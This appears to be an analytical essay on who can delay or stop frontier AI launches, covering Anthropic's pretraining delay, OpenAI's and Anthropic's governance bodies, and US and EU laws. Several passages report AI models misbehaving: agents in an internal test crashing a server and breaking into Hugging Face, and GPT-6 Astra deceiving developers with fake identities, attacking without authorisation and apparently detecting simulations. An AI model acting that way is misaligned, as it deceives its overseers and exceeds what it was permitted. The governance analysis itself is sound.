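On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced another delay. News organisations again disagreed about what the delay covered. Ortutay reported that training would be delayed by at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported a six-week delay in release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

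Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage.

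Anthropic therefore delayed training. This will presumably delay that model's release too, which may be what the headlines about a release meant. But the passage doesn't mention holding back any model that Anthropic had already trained, so it doesn't support the report of a general pause in releases.

Amodei gave two main purposes for delaying pretraining: to better protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. Delaying only the release would do little about theft, since a thief can steal a finished model before it is released. Delaying pretraining is the right kind of stop for this danger because it gives the developer time to improve security before there are weights to steal.

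It was also a relatively easy kind of delay, because Anthropic hadn't yet spent computing power on pretraining the model. The experiments on failing projects suggest that people find it harder to stop when a project is nearly finished. Customers also had no public date to hold the company to, since outsiders learned of the November start only when Amodei said that it had moved.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so the company knew when it adopted the standard that it didn't yet meet it. Anthropic made its rule stricter, as Pfizer did when it dropped its early look at the vaccine data. But Pfizer published its revised protocol with a specific number of cases, while Amodei's passage gives no measure of alignment or security. The company says the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied" with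 progress by January, and only Anthropic can judge whether it is satisfied.

### Rules and judgements

The table checks each case against the five conditions that show whether a stop criterion has held:

| Case | Written first | Results met it | Launch stopped or changed | Text not loosened | Condition for resuming | Rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, 2025 | Yes | No | Delayed for tests | Yes | Finish the tests | Judgement |
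| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Development slowed, release delayed and partly restricted | Yes | Safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient | Rule, with wide discretion |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not shown | Unknown | Cancelled | Unknown | None published | Judgement, as far as is known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not shown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Not applicable | Judgement, as far as is known |
| Claude Mythos | Not shown | Unknown | Restricted | Unknown | Unclear | Judgement |
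| Anthropic's next model | No | Yes, by Amodei's account | Training delayed | Yes, tightened | Anthropic is satisfied | Judgement |

GPT-6 Astra is the only case in which a published threshold clearly contributed to a stop. The threshold was 16 months old, the results met it, and OpenAI cited it on the day it announced the slowdown. The rule required OpenAI to act, but the company decided what to do and when it had done enough. OpenAI also had no announced launch date, so the case provides little evidence of whether the rule would hold under schedule pressure.

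With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI had at least an internal launch date and gave it up, although no known rule required it to. Together, the cases show that AI developers will sometimes stop for safety reasons, but none shows a written criterion stopping a launch that a company had publicly promised for a particular day.

The stops were also fairly short. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after its first warning, and the longest hold, on Mythos, lasted four months. These delays are too short to make the argument about careless rivals very convincing. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both developers had slowed or restricted some releases but that "neither is stopping".

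### Whether the delays were publicity

A company that announces its own delay chooses the timing and the explanation, so the announcement may serve its interests. Reece, a software developer, presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the Journal's story about GPT-6.1 Astra to lower expectations for its developer conference the next day. OpenAI was promising more than 20 other launches there, which probably made the model's absence less disappointing.

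Other events that week also gave OpenAI reason to be cautious. Its president was due at a White House event on AI on 29 September. On the day of the cancellation, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without third-party safety checks, according to 鲍. Releasing a model that staff knew to be less honest and more prone to overreach would have helped the state's case. Outside pressure may therefore partly explain a cancellation that people attribute to OpenAI's bar.

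On the other hand, OpenAI told a newspaper that its newest model was less truthful than the old one, when it could have dropped the unreleased version without saying anything. Reece also expected the news to disappoint developers who had moved to a cheaper Anthropic model, which suggests that OpenAI could lose customers because of the delay.

Anthropic's timing raises similar doubts. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company also had a reputation to repair. A coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and a few days later, on the day the company went public, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters.

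The rise in the share price is poor evidence about the delay, because investors may have been reacting to something else. The same essay announced large staffing changes and called for new laws, and over the preceding weekend people in the industry had shared rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had also made its decision before it could know how the market would respond.

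If investors did reward the delay, a company can gain from missing a launch date. In the cutoff model, a company with a delay cost of 10 and a potential harm of 1,000 launches when the risk is below 1%. If announcing a delay earns goodwill worth 8, the net cost of waiting falls to 2, and the company launches only when the risk is below 0.2%. Publicity makes the company more careful only as long as customers and investors admire delays more than they want the product. A company that stops for this reason also hasn't shown what it would do when stopping is expensive.

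The reported setbacks are real but hard to measure. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving figures. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably not indefinitely give up that many of the people who build its models.

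One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and need its computers for the later stages of their training, which would make the pause part of its normal cycle. Another replied that anyone at the company who saw such a trick would expose it. That may be true of an outright lie, but staff could honestly disagree about whether a gap in the schedule was a sacrifice.

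Anthropic could answer the question with records it presumably already has. A dated plan from before the decision would show whether pretraining had been due to start in November, and computing logs would show how the computers were used instead. Amodei says outside evaluators have begun working inside the company, so Anthropic could let them check both records without publishing anything sensitive. It could also state, before pretraining begins, which security and alignment measures it was waiting for and whether they are in place.

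## Who can stop an AI launch

Most of the people involved in deciding whether to delay an AI launch work for the company that hopes to profit from it. To stop the launch against the company's wishes, a person needs access to the test results, financial independence from the launch, the authority to stop it, and protection from dismissal. Few people have all four. For example, a drug trial's data monitoring board can only recommend a stop, and NASA's administrator could overrule the advice of its technical authority.

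### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and directors

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends whether to deploy a model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go or no-go decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

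OpenAI's advisory group sees the results but has little independence. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so it can decline to reappoint someone who keeps objecting to launches. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". But OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, so they could see a record if the chief executive ignored a warning.

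A committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay releases since September 2024. OpenAI reaffirmed that authority in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained promises from the company in return for not opposing the change. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so it doesn't have to show that a stop criterion was met. On safety questions, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

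The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. Fortune (2025) reported that he can attend the corporation's board meetings and see what its directors learn about safety decisions. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

Kolter has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice and caused other delays by asking for more data. He said the committee met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups, quotes this testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The testimony is the best public evidence that anyone on an AI developer's board has delayed a model. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays caused them little trouble.

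The same lawyers found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. In September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the corporation's board, and OpenAI had until late October to name a second such member. Two directors who joined both boards that summer run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

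The committee also depends on other people to tell it about problems. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. As at NASA, the people with the most authority to stop may not have known about the problems.

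### Anthropic's officer and trust

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, a senior employee in charge of the policy, decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. They had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

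At Anthropic, an officer shares the launch decision and so has more formal power than OpenAI's advisers. But Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, is also a co-founder and presumably owns a large stake in the company, so he has little independence from its revenue.

The trust is more independent, because its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic designed it to elect a majority of the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive. The trust had no direct veto over releases, and replacing the chief executive would be a slow and drastic way to stop one launch. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

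There appears to be no public record of the officer, the board or the trust blocking a release. Amodei described restricting Mythos and later delaying training as company decisions. By contrast, the policy's weaker security requirement of May 2025 needed the board's approval.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release, and Microsoft later listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed. But in 2022, before that review, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its search engine, Bing, in India without their knowledge. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation. Microsoft at first denied the account and later confirmed it.

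Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the test in the Musk case. She didn't think the model had posed a huge risk but said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

The safety board had the right to review the model but no way to keep it from users, because Microsoft already had a copy and ran the search engine. The companies could have built the release software so that nobody could switch on a new model without the board's approval. They would still have needed a procedure for emergencies, but an engineer could not have bypassed the review by not asking for one.

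OpenAI's directors didn't hear about the test from Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says he told them in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman also released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that they asked an expert witness to assume this was true, so his answer isn't evidence of whether it happened.

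### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*). The India test was one of their concerns. He returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Microsoft had also pressed for his return, and the directors who opposed him stepped down.

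The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and nobody legally overruled them. But they depended on employees, who could leave, and on Microsoft, which supplied money and computing power. Many employees also had a direct financial interest in stability because their employer was arranging for them to sell some of their shares.

The directors also had trouble getting reliable information. Tasha McCauley, one of those who left, testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A director who can't trust the chief executive's reports may have no better basis for stopping a launch than an outsider has.

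This crisis is weak evidence about whether directors could have delayed a launch, because it wasn't a dispute over one. Employees might have accepted a six-week hold on a model far more readily than the loss of their chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee has an advantage here, because it can stop a launch without dismissing anyone. But directors considering using that power know that their predecessors lost their seats after confronting Altman. Tech Brew, also summarising the New Yorker's investigation, reports that his allies have since filled the board, and that an independent investigation into the allegations against him ended without a written report.

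### The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

Directors and advisers rely on employees to find problems, so employees need protection too. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

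Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had acted within their jobs while the company was still working out its rules for the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. Wang's case involved a sensitive email. She said she had opened it accidentally because the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she had reported it within minutes.

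OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the firings were justified. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who don't know which rule was broken. The next employee who sees a worrying result may decide not to show it to an outside tester. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whether or not the firings were justified.

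California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees responsible for assessing catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. METR is not on that list, so an employee who gives it information without authorisation may have no protection under this law, even if METR is better placed than the attorney general to understand the problem.

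### The White House and GPT-5.6

On 24 June 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the Trump administration's request. The government would approve access "customer by customer", according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

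Officials worried that such models could find software flaws for foreign militaries or intelligence services to exploit. The White House cleared the launch after technical tests and discussions with OpenAI's executives, and the public release followed on 9 July (Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). That was 15 days after Altman's announcement to staff, close to the "couple of weeks" he had predicted. OpenAI never announced an original date, so the full length of the delay is uncertain.

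The government asked OpenAI to hold the launch, and OpenAI agreed. The government doesn't appear to have relied on any law that let it require this. But earlier that month the administration had used an emergency export control directive to force Anthropic to take Mythos and a companion model offline, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might bring an order. Export controls are a strange tool for stopping a launch, since they exist to limit what foreigners can obtain, not to decide whether a product is safe for people at home.

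Neither OpenAI nor the government published a criterion that GPT-5.6 had to meet or a result that changed officials' minds. The safeguards may have improved during those two weeks, or officials may have finished their tests and found nothing alarming. OpenAI said it didn't want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from people who need them.

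US review before release remains voluntary. An executive order that Trump signed in June calls for a process that lets developers share models with the government 30 days before release. OpenAI told the administration about its plan to delay Astra in August, and the companies that signed the White House accord in September accepted safety audits, but neither step gives officials a general power to block a release. A bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain incidents, but not before a launch. It was still in committee in early September, according to The Next Web (2026).

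An informal process also depends on what the president wants. The White House could ask a company to hurry instead of wait, as the pressure for a vaccine before the 2020 election showed.

### What the laws allow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a large developer's published framework binding, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the state can't block a launch or require a stricter threshold under this law. The company chooses which document to submit. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework, which omits the instruction to halt development of a model rated Critical.

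The fine is small compared with the revenue at stake. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. In the cutoff model, a fine of that size adds almost nothing to B, the penalty for breaking the rule, although a lawsuit could do more damage by making the breach public.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Starting in January 2027, the amended law will require developers to follow their frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it won't let the state veto a release.

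The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and have them withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million, about 11 days of revenue.

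The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties, but it doesn't make every promise in a company's safety framework legally binding. Companies can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign the code's safety chapter promise to follow a framework and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable.

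Developers don't need a licence from the European Commission to launch a model, so the Commission can block a launch only if it learns enough about the model in time. Its power over sales also stops at the EU's borders. If it kept a model from European customers, the developer could still sell that model in the United States and have its own staff use it to build the next one.

The table compares the existing arrangements, using Anthropic's 2024 rules for its officer and trust:

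| Decider or adviser | Access to results | Independence from revenue | Power to stop | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Good | Weak | None, it recommends | Weak |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Depends on company reports | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Good | Weak | Shared with the chief executive | Weak |
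| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives the decision and evidence | Strong | Indirect, through the board | Fairly strong |
| White House officials | Depends on cooperation | Strong, but open to political pressure | By request, or sometimes export controls | Weak |
| European Commission | Can demand access | Strong | Yes, within the EU | Strong |
| California's attorney general | Mostly company reports | Strong | None under SB 53 | Strong, as an elected official |

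### Who should decide

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) praised OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that no private company should make such decisions, because companies profit from having the best model and a competitor may not behave well even if OpenAI does. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. McCauley drew a similar lesson from her time on OpenAI's board and called for stronger regulation.

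Jackson's best evidence concerns the model that OpenAI did release, GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. OpenAI's tests before the launch had shown that Astra went beyond its task much less often. The two sets of tests covered different situations, and Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But someone deciding on the launch should have seen both sets of results.

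A regulator with power only over releases would still miss some of the danger. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing internal tests. An independent regulator can also make a poor decision despite having good evidence, as the FDA did when it approved aducanumab.

Amodei's November proposals would let the government block the training or release of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and outside evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access", as Ortutay reports. These evaluators would have good access to results and, if the law protected their positions, a company couldn't remove them for an unwelcome finding. Altman promised similar access in September, but a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily.

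Amodei also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would be a substantial pause, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at intervals of 56 and 75 days. A fixed wait needs little judgement once it begins, and managers can plan for it. But someone must decide which models count as "much stronger", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by describing a large advance as several small ones.

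Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

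GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates Kaplan's first objection. OpenAI planned to keep Astra's base model and repeat the reinforcement learning, so a limit on the base model's perplexity would either allow both the cancelled model and an honest replacement or block both. Such a limit might help control how fast capabilities grow, but it couldn't replace tests of how a finished model behaves. The proposal also needs someone to judge whether safeguards are adequate. If the companies judge one another, they may approve a rival's weak safeguards in exchange for approval of their own, or reject good ones to slow the rival down.

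David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In this view, leading companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. If mandatory testing cost $20 million per model, for example, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford who supports independent oversight, also worries about companies capturing regulation for their own benefit (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

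Sacks's objection is weaker against rules that apply only to the most capable models. California exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its rules on published frameworks, and the wait Amodei suggests would fall mainly on the leaders, including Anthropic. Capture could still happen later, if officials came to rely on those companies to write the tests or hoped to work for them. That is a reason to pay for independent testers and publish their criteria, but it doesn't show that the companies should keep the decision. The GPT-5.6 delay also suggests that the government will sometimes intervene even when no law limits how it does so.
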